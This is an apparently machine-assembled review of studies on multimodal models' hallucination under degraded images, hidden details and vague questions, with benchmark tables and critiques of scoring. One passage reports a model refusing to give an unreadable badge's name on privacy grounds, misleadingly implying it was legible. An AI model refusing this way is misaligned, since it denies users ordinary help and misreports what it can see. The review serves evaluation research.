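Lowering image quality sometimes raises a model's accuracy. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow and fog to the images in several standard tests. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B scored 26.5% with the original images and 30.7% with fog added. The older LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored slightly higher on MathVista with all five corruptions, by about one point on average.

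Other results in the same paper look very different. Here are the MathVista scores of Phi-3-Vision, a small Microsoft model from 2024, with and without motion blur:

| Type of question | Original | Motion blur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 45.2% | 32.5% | −12.7 |
| Charts and other figures | 57.6% | 27.9% | −29.7 |
| Math word problems | 31.2% | 15.6% | −15.6 |
| Textbook questions | 54.4% | 44.9% | −9.5 |
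| General questions about images | 36.9% | 33.0% | −3.9 |
| Geometry problems | 41.8% | 43.8% | +2.0 |

Blur halved the model's score on questions about figures but barely affected geometry problems, where the two-point gain could easily be chance. MathVista also sorts its questions by the reasoning they need, and on geometry reasoning the same model fell from 41.0% to 39.7%. Blur probably hurt figure questions more because it makes axis labels unreadable, while a blurred triangle is still recognizable.

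The paper's fog results for Phi-3-Vision and Phi-3.5-Vision are identical to their results on the original images in every category. A match across so many scores suggests a mistake in the experiment, so these results aren't good evidence that fog is harmless.

Xing and colleagues suggest that corrupting an image can help a model concentrate on the parts that matter. In LLaVA-v1.5-7B, attention (the weight the model gives to different parts of the image) generally became more concentrated as images got worse. They measured this on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where corruption raised the model's accuracy by less than one point at best. This correlation in a single old model doesn't establish that better focus produced the extra right answers.

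A simpler explanation is that the two LLaVA models were usually wrong to begin with. Suppose corruption turns 10.0% of wrong answers right and 23.2% of right answers wrong, as in BENCH-C. For a model with clean accuracy a, the change in accuracy is:

change = 0.100 × (1 − a) − 0.232 × a

This is zero when a is about 0.30, so a model that starts below 30% would gain from corruption and one that starts above 30% would lose, even if the corruption made no picture easier to understand. Both LLaVA models started below 30% on MathVista. Qwen2.5-VL-3B started at 61.6% and didn't gain from any of the five corruptions.

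The calculation is only an illustration, since the flip rates come from other models and from questions chosen for their sensitivity. Sui and colleagues found that the most severe corruptions turned more wrong answers right but did even more damage to answers that had been right. They reach a similar view, interpreting the gains as instability rather than better understanding.

### Why the results differ

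The effect of lowering image quality depends largely on how much fine detail the question needs. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) shrank 1,200 images to 12 sizes, from 1,344 pixels down to 112 on the longer side. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL. For each type of task, they fitted a straight line to accuracy across all the models and sizes.

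According to those lines, going from the largest size to the smallest lowers accuracy by about 2 points on questions about the overall scene and 46 on reading text. The real relationship for text isn't a straight line, because accuracy is poor at small sizes, climbs steeply once the letters become legible, and then levels off. Accuracy on reading text also fell in the corruption tests. In the study by Xing and colleagues, motion blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 77.9% to 61.4%, and defocus blur lowered it to 54.2%.

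Many questions can also be answered without the picture. When Saxena and colleagues removed the images, the nine models still scored about 41% on MMBench and 24% on MMMU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. With clean images, they averaged 88% and 36%. The images therefore added about 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, so damaging them can't lower MMMU-Pro scores much.

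Qwen3-VL-4B is an extreme case, scoring 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean images and 24.4% with none, a difference of 7.1 points. Its average score across all 133 settings was slightly higher with corrupted images than with clean ones. Elastic warping at high severity lowered the score by 7.4 points, to slightly below the score with no images. A benchmark with many questions where images help this little can make a model look robust when it is mostly relying on its language prior and the wording of the options.

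The way a model resizes its input also affects its results. Some models, such as Qwen2.5-VL, process a picture at its original size, so a small picture produces few image tokens. Others, such as LLaVA-OneVision, split a large picture into smaller tiles and add a thumbnail. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than LLaVA-OneVision at the largest image size (59.9% against 53.8%) but lower at the smallest (36.2% against 42.0%).

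Li and colleagues also changed the number of image tokens without changing the visible content, by adding a blank border to 448-pixel images. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 55.3% when the border brought the image to 896 pixels, then fell to 52.5% at 1,344. The border contained no information, so these small changes must come from how the model processes its input. Something similar may explain part of the damage from enlargement in *VLM-RobustBench*, because a picture six times as wide shows the same scene but reaches the model in a very different form.

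### Evidence from newer models

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, included Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than most models in this research but older than the strongest public ones of December 2026. They applied blur, low contrast, rotation of up to 20 degrees and cropping to multiple-choice questions in chemistry and mathematics. On the chemistry questions from ScienceQA, average accuracy changed as follows:

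| Model | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% |

The scores on clean images are hard to believe. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on them than GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Claude's accuracy rose to 68.7% in a separate test that cropped the same images from one side. On a harder chemistry set, it scored 0% with intact images and 13.6% with cropped ones.

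Rehman and Shafique argue against an implementation error as the cause of their results because repeated runs gave the same result. But those runs used the same prompt and the same program for extracting answers, so a fault in either would have affected every run. These results are weak evidence about how well recent models handle poor images.

One example from *BRUCE* is more informative about hallucination because the researchers recorded the model's reasoning. The model had to compare the acid strengths of four molecules shown in a picture. It answered correctly as the researchers cropped more and more of the image, then switched to a wrong answer when most of it was gone. It never mentioned that parts of the molecules were missing. Its reasoning was coherent but based on a misreading of their structures. This is close to a hallucination, although one printed example can't show how common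 the behaviour is.

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) paired 229 charts with written reports that supported a different answer to the same question. They either degraded the chart with blur and noise or corrupted letters in the report, and let models write their own answers. Both GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash shifted away from the chart when it was degraded more than they shifted away from the report when it was corrupted.

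The direction depended on the task. When the picture was an arithmetic problem printed as an image, GPT-5.6-Luna reacted more strongly to damage in the text. Relying on the more legible source is sensible, and an answer taken from the report isn't invented. But the prompt required a single answer, so Ghosh and colleagues couldn't measure how often the models would otherwise have answered that the chart was unreadable.

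## What do models say about text they cannot read and objects they cannot see?

When researchers blur or shrink a picture, some evidence usually survives, so it can be hard to tell whether a model invented a wrong answer or misread the picture. They can avoid this problem by using pictures that lack the detail entirely. Some researchers hide letters in a document, some generate clocks that show no time, and some remove an object from a scene. If a model then states a particular letter, time or object as fact, it is hallucinating, even if it guesses correctly.

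### Documents with missing letters

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, built a test called KIE-HVQA from identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. They blurred or covered parts of the text that answers each question, then labeled the affected characters by how legible they were. A model should copy every recognizable character, even if it is damaged, and leave a space for any character that nobody could recognize.

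Their example is the word "Beautiful" with the "e" partly covered and the "t" and "i" completely hidden. The right transcription is "Beau", two spaces and "ful". To score a reply, they count the edits (characters to add, delete or change) needed to turn it into the right transcription:

similarity = 1 − edits ÷ length of the longer text

Applying the formula to some possible replies shows what it rewards:

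| Reply | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Beau", two spaces, "ful" | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Beautiful" | 2 | 0.78 |
| "Beauful" | 2 | 0.78 |
| "Beau" | 5 | 0.44 |

A model scores higher if it leaves the hidden letters blank than if it fills them in. But inventing "ti" lowers the score no more than closing up the gap does, and stopping after "Beau" lowers it more than either, even though the model has invented nothing. A reply such as "part of this word is covered" would score very low. The similarity score therefore doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates.

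He et al. calculated this similarity separately for clear characters, unclear characters and the final answer, then averaged the three. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL for the task, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the same three similarities. The scores below are percentages on the 400 test questions, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

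| Model | Clear characters | Unclear characters | Final answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| Trained 7B model | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

The trained model beat GPT-4o by about 28 points, which He and colleagues describe as a gain in "hallucination-free accuracy". Some of that gain probably has little to do with hallucination. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters than on unclear ones, which would be very strange if the scores measured only reading. It also matched the trained model's score on a standard test of questions about text in everyday scenes. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o had not learned to sort characters into the categories used in the scoring.

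The gain over the untrained model is uncertain too. The published results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL are identical in every column, so at least one set must be a mistake.

A comparison of rewards gives better evidence that a model can learn to leave gaps. A version rewarded only for clear characters scored 44.15 on unclear ones, compared with 61.34 for the version with all three rewards.

### Invented text behind a low error rate

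Real archives contain unintentional damage. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested text-reading systems on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten, from the period of Uruguay's military dictatorship (1973–1985). They compared four conventional programs with 13 vision-language models. Because the archive is sensitive, they chose only models that could run on their own computers.

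The standard measure for this work is the character error rate, or CER:

CER = (changed + missing + added characters) ÷ characters in the correct transcription

Qwen 3.6, an open model from 2026, had the lowest median character error rate (CER) when it reasoned before answering, at 1.72%. Tesseract, a long-established conventional text-recognition program, had a median of 11.86%. Qwen's mean was 11.17% because it failed badly on a few pages. Some models skipped large parts of a page and others got stuck repeating themselves, which the error rate does capture.

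Small amounts of invented text barely affect the character error rate (CER). On a page of 2,000 characters, a CER of 1.72% is about 34 wrong characters. These could be 34 scattered misreadings, which a historian would probably notice, or two full names that do not appear on the page.

Gardella and colleagues instructed the models they compared not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable text as illegible. In one region with no recoverable text, most of the models still wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' language priors.

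Several models also added names to lists that were readable. Others replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the print was clear. Poor image quality can't explain those errors, but they would do just as much harm to an archive that relied on the transcriptions.

The models also sometimes corrected the original spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled "avejas" but not "permamentes". Such a correction adds only one or two character errors to the CER and makes the text easier to read, but it misreports what is written on the page.

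Gardella and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count them. Their study shows that a very accurate transcription can contain invented text, but not how often that happens.

### Badges and clocks under pressure

Ghost-100 is a set of computer-generated pictures for testing how models respond when a user insists on an answer but the requested detail is missing. *Tone Matters* introduced it in January 2026 with 600 pictures and tested three small open models. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* expanded it to 800 pictures in April 2026 and tested nine open models.

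The larger version has eight categories of 100 pictures each. Three categories show badges whose text is blurred, missing or replaced with gibberish. Three more show clocks or watches with no readable time. In the last two, the scene suggests an object that isn't there, such as a microphone in front of a speaker.

For each picture the researchers used five prompts of increasing force. For a badge they were roughly:

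1. Is the name clearly visible? Answer yes or no.
2. Please attempt to transcribe the name.
3. Accurately transcribe the name.
4. You are required to provide the name.
5. Immediately provide the name, without refusing or explaining.

The printed examples show how a model can go from admitting that it can't read something to making up an answer. The model answered no when asked whether the time on a watch was clearly visible. When asked to attempt a transcription, it said that glare distorted the display but that the time seemed to be about 3:13. Under the strongest prompt, it stated 3:13 without qualification.

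For another clock, the model answered "approximately 10:10" to the third prompt. It gave the same time to the fourth and added that advertisers like to show it because the hands look symmetrical. Such advertisements may well be where the answer came from. It answered 9:07 to the fifth, but described an hour hand just past the 8 and a minute hand at the 7, which do not match that time.

Models do not always invent an answer when pressed for one. When the researchers demanded the name on an unreadable badge, one model refused to disclose it, citing privacy and security. But this refusal implies that the name is legible, so a user would not learn that the badge is unreadable and would have no reason to take another photograph.

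The table shows the April study's hallucination rates for five of its nine models under the mildest and strongest prompts, with all eight categories combined.

| Model | Mildest prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.62% | 63.75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.12% | 41.75% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.38% | 37.62% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | about 14% | about 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.50% | 0.12% |

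Gemma's rate peaked at 13.50% under the third prompt, then fell almost to zero. In the January study, the rate for each of the three models also fell at some point as the prompts became more forceful. The researchers suggest that hostile wording triggers refusals that models learned in safety training, while a firm but polite demand does not.

The April study gives no separate rates for blurred text or clocks, but it reports that most models came close to inventing a time for every clock under the strongest prompt. The overall rates show that at least two of the nine models did not. The 300 clock pictures make up 37.5% of the set, so a model that invented a time for every clock would have an overall rate of at least 37.5%. InternVL2.5-8B's overall rate was about 14%, so it invented a time for no more than 39% of the clocks. Gemma's was 0.12%, which is one picture out of 800.

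These figures are best treated as approximate. The study's text and its summary table give different averages for InternVL2.5-8B, 3.42% and 14.40%. The study also used a model judge, which rated each response from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an elaborate invention). At one prompt level, InternVL2.5-8B's average rating was 1.01, so at most 0.5% of its responses could have scored 3 or more, the judge's threshold for hallucination. The rules that produced the 14% figure must have counted many responses that the judge rated below 3.

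An automated check also found that 717 of the 800 pictures clearly met the design. Only 79% of one category of digital clocks passed, partly because some displays may show a readable time. A model that read such a display correctly would be marked as hallucinating.

The prompts differ in the question they ask as well as in tone. The first is a yes/no question about whether the name is visible, while the second asks for the name, which implies that it is readable. All three models in the January study hallucinated far more with the second prompt, but the change of question may account for much of that increase. For missing objects, the strongest prompt tells the model to answer "present" unless it is completely certain that the object is absent, so a model that answers "present" may simply be following the instruction.

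### A bathroom without its sink

Most bathrooms have a sink, so a model that mentions one when describing a bathroom is usually right. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, built the Masked-Object-Hallucination benchmark from pictures in which an expected object like this is missing. They used an object detector to find everyday items in ordinary photographs, then masked every example of one type of object. They repeated the detection and masking until the detector found no more objects of that type.

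Several models from the Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 families then described each masked picture ten times. Yang and colleagues kept a picture only if every model mentioned the missing object in at least five of its ten descriptions, which left about 800 pictures. The models most often hallucinated objects you would expect in the scene: sinks in bathrooms, boats by the water and trains on railroads.

They then tested models in two ways. One was to ask whether any example of the masked object was visible, and the other was to request a detailed description. The two LLaVA-1.5 models, which date from 2023, hallucinated at these rates:

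| Model | Said yes when asked about the object | Mentioned it in a description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 69.5% | 67.9% |

Yang and colleagues chose the pictures because they made models hallucinate, and LLaVA-1.5 was among the models they used to choose them. That choice almost guarantees a description rate well above 50%, so these rates don't measure how often the models invent objects in ordinary pictures. The benchmark is more useful for comparing versions of a model on the same difficult pictures and for showing which objects a scene suggests.

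The surroundings may also contain clues to what the mask covers. A mask in the middle of a railroad track could well cover a train, so a hedged guess of a train would be reasonable.

### Knowing when an object is hidden

A good model should abstain when the evidence is missing, but it should also answer when the evidence is there. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both with computer-generated rooms, where they knew the position and size of every object. They placed one object between the camera and another, and measured how much of the second object remained visible:

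visible fraction = pixels showing with the obstruction ÷ pixels showing without it

The researchers treated an object as fully hidden if less than 5% of it was visible. They asked models whether the object was visible, where it was relative to another object, which of two objects was closer, and which was larger. When the object was fully hidden, only the first kind of question could be answered from the picture. Every question was multiple-choice, and the other three kinds included the option "Cannot determine", which the prompt told models to choose if the picture didn't contain enough evidence.

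Precision and recall measure how well a model used that option. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. A model that always abstained would have 100% recall but only 22% precision, because 22% of the questions were unanswerable.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
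| GPT-4o | 41.9% | 63.6% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.9% | 8.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.5% | 21.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.7% | 49.4% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.8% | 51.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.3% | 42.0% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.4% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 54.0% | 8.3% | 62.9% |

No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall. All eight are older than the strongest public models of December 2026. Gemini 3 Flash came closest and improved on Gemini 2.5 Flash in every column. But newer models didn't always abstain more often. GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI models, abstained on 63.6% of the unanswerable questions, while GPT-5.4 did so on 21.1%. Abstaining so often also left GPT-4o with the lowest accuracy on answerable questions, and more than half of its abstentions were mistakes.

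GPT-5-mini gave a specific answer to about 92% of the unanswerable questions, although it could have chosen "Cannot determine". Each of those answers was a claim about an object the model couldn't see, so the figure is close to a hallucination rate. It isn't exactly one because the questions were multiple-choice.

The models did well on questions about whether an object was visible, so they could usually tell when something was hidden. But they often failed to conclude that they couldn't say where the hidden object was or how large it was.

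A small check on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a similar result. On 150 unanswerable questions, it abstained 56.0% of the time with the picture and 49.3% with only the text. Adding the picture, in which the object was hidden, led to only ten more abstentions. The rate was almost the same, 56.7%, when the researchers removed the answer options and let the model reply with one word.

### Good guesses stated as facts

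These tests treat a detail as either available or missing, but many pictures fall in between. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, divided 1,721 questions about short, silent video clips into three groups for a test called ClueProbe:

- Answerable questions, which the video settles.
- Guessable questions, where visible clues narrow the answer to a few possibilities. In one clip, only the neck of a stringed instrument is in view, so it could be a guitar, a bass or a ukulele.
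- Unanswerable questions, where nothing in the video favours one answer over another. One asks for the colour of the hair of the person wearing the camera.

The ten models tested included GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both from 2026. These two are much closer to the strongest public models of December 2026 than most of the models in this research. A model judge classified each response as a definite answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. Its labels matched a human's on 195 of 200 responses.

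With a plain prompt asking for a brief, direct answer based only on the video, GPT-6.1 Terra gave definite answers to 48.5% of the unanswerable questions, hedged on 3.6% and refused 47.9%. The video supports none of the definite answers, so the 48.5% rate is close to a direct measure of hallucination. Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 39.4% of the questions, and the eight open models refused between 2.9% and 26.5%.

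A second prompt explicitly allowed a direct answer, a hedged guess or a refusal. With this prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra gave definite answers to only 6.3% of the unanswerable questions, so it could often detect that the evidence was missing. The plain prompt asked for a direct answer, which probably made the model less likely to report missing evidence.

The models also erred on the guessable questions, by rarely saying that their answers were guesses. Under the plain prompt, the ten models gave an answer that fitted the clues for 76.8% of these questions on average, compared with 47.6% without the video, so they were clearly using what they saw. But they presented that answer as a guess only 1.1% of the time, so someone who heard "a guitar" would not know that the model had seen only part of the neck.

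Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared naturally unanswerable questions with questions made unanswerable by replacing the video with a blank clip. Under the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 40.0% of the natural set and 73.0% of the blank-clip set. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 27.0% and 43.0%. A missing detail in an otherwise normal scene is harder to notice than a blank screen, so tests that blank out an entire picture may make models look more cautious than they are with everyday photographs.

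Telling five of the models that the video clearly showed the answer had little effect in this study. It never lowered their refusal rate on unanswerable questions by more than four points. Suggesting a wrong answer had a much larger effect on the three open models in that group. Under the plain prompt, they adopted the suggestion on 19% to 73% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 6.1% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

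### Blur compared with cropping

Blur leaves weak evidence, such as the colour of a label, the length of a word or the shape of a logo. Cropping removes the evidence of what lies outside the frame, so only the surroundings can suggest an answer. Both can lead to hallucination. A model may give a definite reading of a blurred word on too little evidence, or report a sink outside the frame because the photo shows a bathroom.

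ClueProbe allows a rough comparison because it records why each answer was missing. One group of unanswerable questions concerns things that were out of the frame or hidden. Another concerns things in view but too small or blurred to identify, such as the product name on a distant bucket. The table shows how often each model refused to answer under the prompt that allowed guesses and refusals.

| Model | Out of frame or hidden | Too small or blurred |
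|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.8% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.5% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 35.9% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.7% | 56.0% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 86.9% | 92.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 75.8% | 82.9% |

The two strongest models refused more often when the target was out of view than when it was blurred. Six of the eight open models refused more often when it was blurred, two of them by more than 20 points. Weaker models may depend more on a visible sign that something is wrong, such as blur, and a cropped picture has nothing to mark what is missing. The stronger models may notice that the target is absent but be more willing to answer questions about a blurred one.

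A model that refuses less often doesn't necessarily hallucinate more. GPT-6.1 Terra did not refuse about 75 of the 216 questions about small or blurred targets. It gave only about 40 definite answers to unanswerable questions of all kinds, so at least about 35 of the 75 replies must have been hedged guesses. For a blurred target, a hedged guess may be a sensible use of weak evidence, even if the annotators judged the evidence too weak to support an answer.

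The comparison also groups cropped objects with hidden ones and blurred objects with tiny ones, and the two groups contain different questions about different things. The product photographs that blind people took can't answer the question either, because researchers scored the captions only for accuracy. A fair test would blur the target in one copy of a clear photograph and crop it out of another, ask the same question about both, and count the specific invented details in each answer.

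## How do vague and ambiguous questions lead to wrong answers?

A sharp, well-framed photograph can still lead to a wrong answer if the question leaves out information the model needs. Sometimes the model can find that information in the picture. If it can't, it has to respond with a clarifying question, cover several possible meanings or guess. Some of those guesses are hallucinations, but many are true statements about something other than what the user meant.

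### Four gaps in a question

The examples below come from real Korean forum posts, except for the skier question, which GPT-5 wrote for a test.

- An unclear referent: someone posts a photo of a ceiling fitting and asks, "How do I remove this?" The picture shows several parts, and the asker means the one left behind after the hook came off.
- Several possible objects: the question is "What color is this skier's jacket?", but the slope is full of skiers.
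- Missing context outside the image: a player posts a screenshot and asks whether there are more baby dragons besides the three shown. The answer depends on the game and the quest, and the player names neither.
- An unstated purpose: a player circles an item in a screenshot and asks what it is. The answer that the community favoured also explained how to make the item and where to install it.

These gaps lead to different errors. A model that picks the wrong skier may mislead the user without hallucinating, as with the two cans side by side. If a model only names the circled item, its answer is true but leaves out what the player needed. A model that confidently gives the wrong name for the dragon game is hallucinating, because the screenshot doesn't support that name.

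### One "this", many possible objects

Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, tested how models respond when a word like "this" could refer to one object, a few or many. They sorted questions into four levels and assigned a preferred response to each:

| Level | Example | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| 0: clear question | "What food is on the baking tray?" | Answer directly |
| 1: one obvious candidate | "What toppings are on this?", with a hot dog filling the picture | Say that "this" means the hot dog, then answer |
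| 2: two or three candidates | "What is on this plate?", with two plates in view | Describe both plates |
| 3: many candidates | "What color is this skier's jacket?" | Ask which skier |

The photographs came from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked the objects. Jang and Kim scored each object's prominence, basing 70% of the score on its size and 30% on its position relative to the centre. Pictures with one prominent object went into Level 1, two or three into Level 2, and five or more into Level 3. GPT-5 then wrote the questions and the preferred responses. The test set has 3,600 questions, 900 per level, and two people approved each question.

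GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, classified each answer as one of the four responses and rated whether it was faithful to the image, whatever its strategy. The last column below gives the share of answers rated unfaithful, which is close to a hallucination rate. All the models date from 2025 and are older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Unfaithful answers |
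|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 99.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 18.9% |
| InternVL3-2B | 96.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 23.4% |
| InternVL3-2B, trained | 98.8% | 80.0% | 59.7% | 78.0% | 19.6% |

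Before training, the models nearly always gave a single answer, as if every question were clear. In one example, the picture contains several baseball bats and none stands out, but GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen each answered about just one of them. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did better than the others at Level 2, perhaps because it tends to list possibilities whenever it is unsure, regardless of how ambiguous the question is.

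The near-zero scores at Level 1 make the models' performance look worse than it was. A model that answered "mustard and ketchup" would have interpreted the question correctly, but the preferred response also had to state that "this" meant the hot dog. Jang and Kim treated Levels 0 and 1 as the same strategy, answering directly, when they asked people which strategy they would use.

Levels 2 and 3 reveal a real weakness, although the distinction between them is unclear. In a sample of 50 questions from each level, a majority of the three annotators chose the preferred strategy for only 32. When there are three or four possibilities, some people would list them and others would ask for clarification. The trained Qwen model matched the dataset's labels more often than the annotators did, so it probably learned some of the dataset's conventions as well as a general skill.

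GPT-5's usual error on Level 3 questions was to answer about an object that the user might not have meant, which is a poor choice of strategy rather than a hallucination. Only 1.6% of its answers across all levels were unfaithful to the image. Even if all of those were replies to Level 3 questions, the rate at that level would be 6.4%. GPT-5 therefore described something accurately in at least 93% of its Level 3 answers, but it asked for clarification in less than 1%.

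Training changed the models' strategies much more than it changed how often they hallucinated. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's overall strategy score rose from 32.8% to 86.3%, but its share of unfaithful answers fell by only about one percentage point. InternVL3-2B's share of unfaithful answers rose from 23.4% to 33.9% after training on example answers, then fell to 19.6% after a second stage of training that penalized factual errors.

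Jang and Kim don't report unfaithful answers separately for each level, so their study can't show whether ambiguity itself makes models hallucinate more. The test is also somewhat artificial because GPT-5 wrote the questions for other people's photographs, so nobody had a particular skier in mind. When people take a photo to ask about "this", they usually point the camera at it, which gives the model a clue that these pictures lack.

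### 653 questions from Korean forums

Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, used questions that people had asked for their own reasons. They collected questions with images and answers from nine Korean websites, including a general question-and-answer site and forums for gaming, science and coding. They then filtered them heavily to make a benchmark called HAERAE-Vision:

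| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions with images and answers | 86,052 |
| Remove unsafe, subjective and time-dependent questions | 43,381 |
| Remove questions that three older models answered well | 5,360 |
| Remove questions that don't need the image | 1,040 |
| Have people review the questions and scoring criteria | 653 |

For scoring, a language model turned each community answer into a checklist of one to five criteria. A model judge, GPT-5-Mini, gave each criterion 1 point if the response met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it didn't:

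score for a response = points earned ÷ number of criteria

A model's overall score is its average over all 653 questions, as a percentage. The circled item mentioned earlier comes from the game Stardew Valley. To earn the full score of 1 on that question, a response must meet four criteria: identify the item as a sap tap, say that it goes only on fully grown trees, explain how to get one, and note that the sap takes time to collect. "That's a sap tap" is correct but earns 0.25. A response that met all four criteria but also invented something about the screenshot would still earn 1.

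Choi and colleagues tested 45 models on the original questions, and none reached 50%. They then paired each question with an explicit rewrite and gave both versions to six models. For example, the question about the ceiling fitting became a request to remove the metal part left after detaching a white ring-shaped hanger. They also tested two models on both versions with web search. All the models date from 2025.

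| Model | Original | Original with search | Rewrite | Rewrite with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | not tested | 56.7% | not tested |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2% | not tested | 43.0% | not tested |

The rewritten questions raised GPT-5's score by 9.6 points and doubled GPT-5-Nano's. Web search on the original question raised GPT-5's score by only 7.6 points. Choi and colleagues argue that a model can't search effectively until the user's meaning is clear, because a question such as "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for.

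The benefits of rewriting the question and using search partly overlap. Used together, the two raised GPT-5's score by 11.7 points, less than the 17.1-point sum of their separate gains. Search added less once the rewrite had named a game or a product.

### How much of the gain comes from a clearer question?

The rewrites added information as well as clarifying what the user wanted. GPT-5.1 wrote them with web search, following instructions to describe relevant details from the image and to make each question answerable without it. The rewrite of the dragon question names the game, Genshin Impact, and the character who gives the quest, so a model no longer had to recognize the game from the screenshot.

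The rewrites may also contain information from the answers. The instructions allowed GPT-5.1 to look up names that the question "or associated answer" strongly implied, so it apparently had access to the community's answer. Three people checked every rewrite against its images and removed terms that were too specific. They may have caught the obvious hints, but a name taken from the answer could still narrow the problem a lot.

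The 9.6-point gain therefore combines the effects of a clearer request, help in recognizing the picture, and some knowledge of the subject. A test could separate these by keeping the original question and adding a caption with the same visual details. If "Are there more?" plus the caption scored as well as the full rewrite, the vague wording wouldn't be the main problem.

A small English trial gives another reason to doubt that vagueness explains the whole gain. Choi and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The rewrites added 4.8 points for GPT-5, 6.6 for GPT-5-Mini, 6.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.2 for GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5-Nano gained the least here, although it had gained by far the most in Korean. Its large gain in Korean may have had more to do with unfamiliar Korean products, games and software than with a small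 model's general trouble with vague questions.

The filtering affects the results in more than one direction. Choi and colleagues kept questions that three older models had answered incorrectly as originally worded, which leaves out vague questions that models handle easily. They also removed questions with several valid interpretations, and annotators reworded some of the remaining unclear ones. HAERAE-Vision therefore contains many underspecified questions but few ambiguous ones, so it can't measure how much harm ambiguity does.

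None of these scores measures hallucination. The closest evidence comes from an analysis in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled the errors in every response that scored below 100%, for six models. It could give a response more than one label. Converting the published figures to shares of all 3,918 responses gives the following:

| Type of error | Original questions | Rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a required fact | 68% | 50% |
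| Misidentifies something in the image | 17% | 13% |
| Refers to the wrong part of the image | 4% | 12% |

Rewriting the questions mostly reduced omissions. Misidentifications, which are often hallucinations, fell by only about three percentage points. In one example, models mistook orange bags beside a rural road for road safety markers or wasp traps. The bags were sandbags for winter snow, and clarifying the question didn't give the models that information.

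Errors in which the response referred to the wrong part of the image became more common with the rewritten questions, but this may be partly an effect of labeling. Of these errors, 87% were in responses that had also been wrong with the original question, usually with a different label. Some of the original responses may have been given another label because they were too vague to refer to any part of the image.

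### Missing information and false premises

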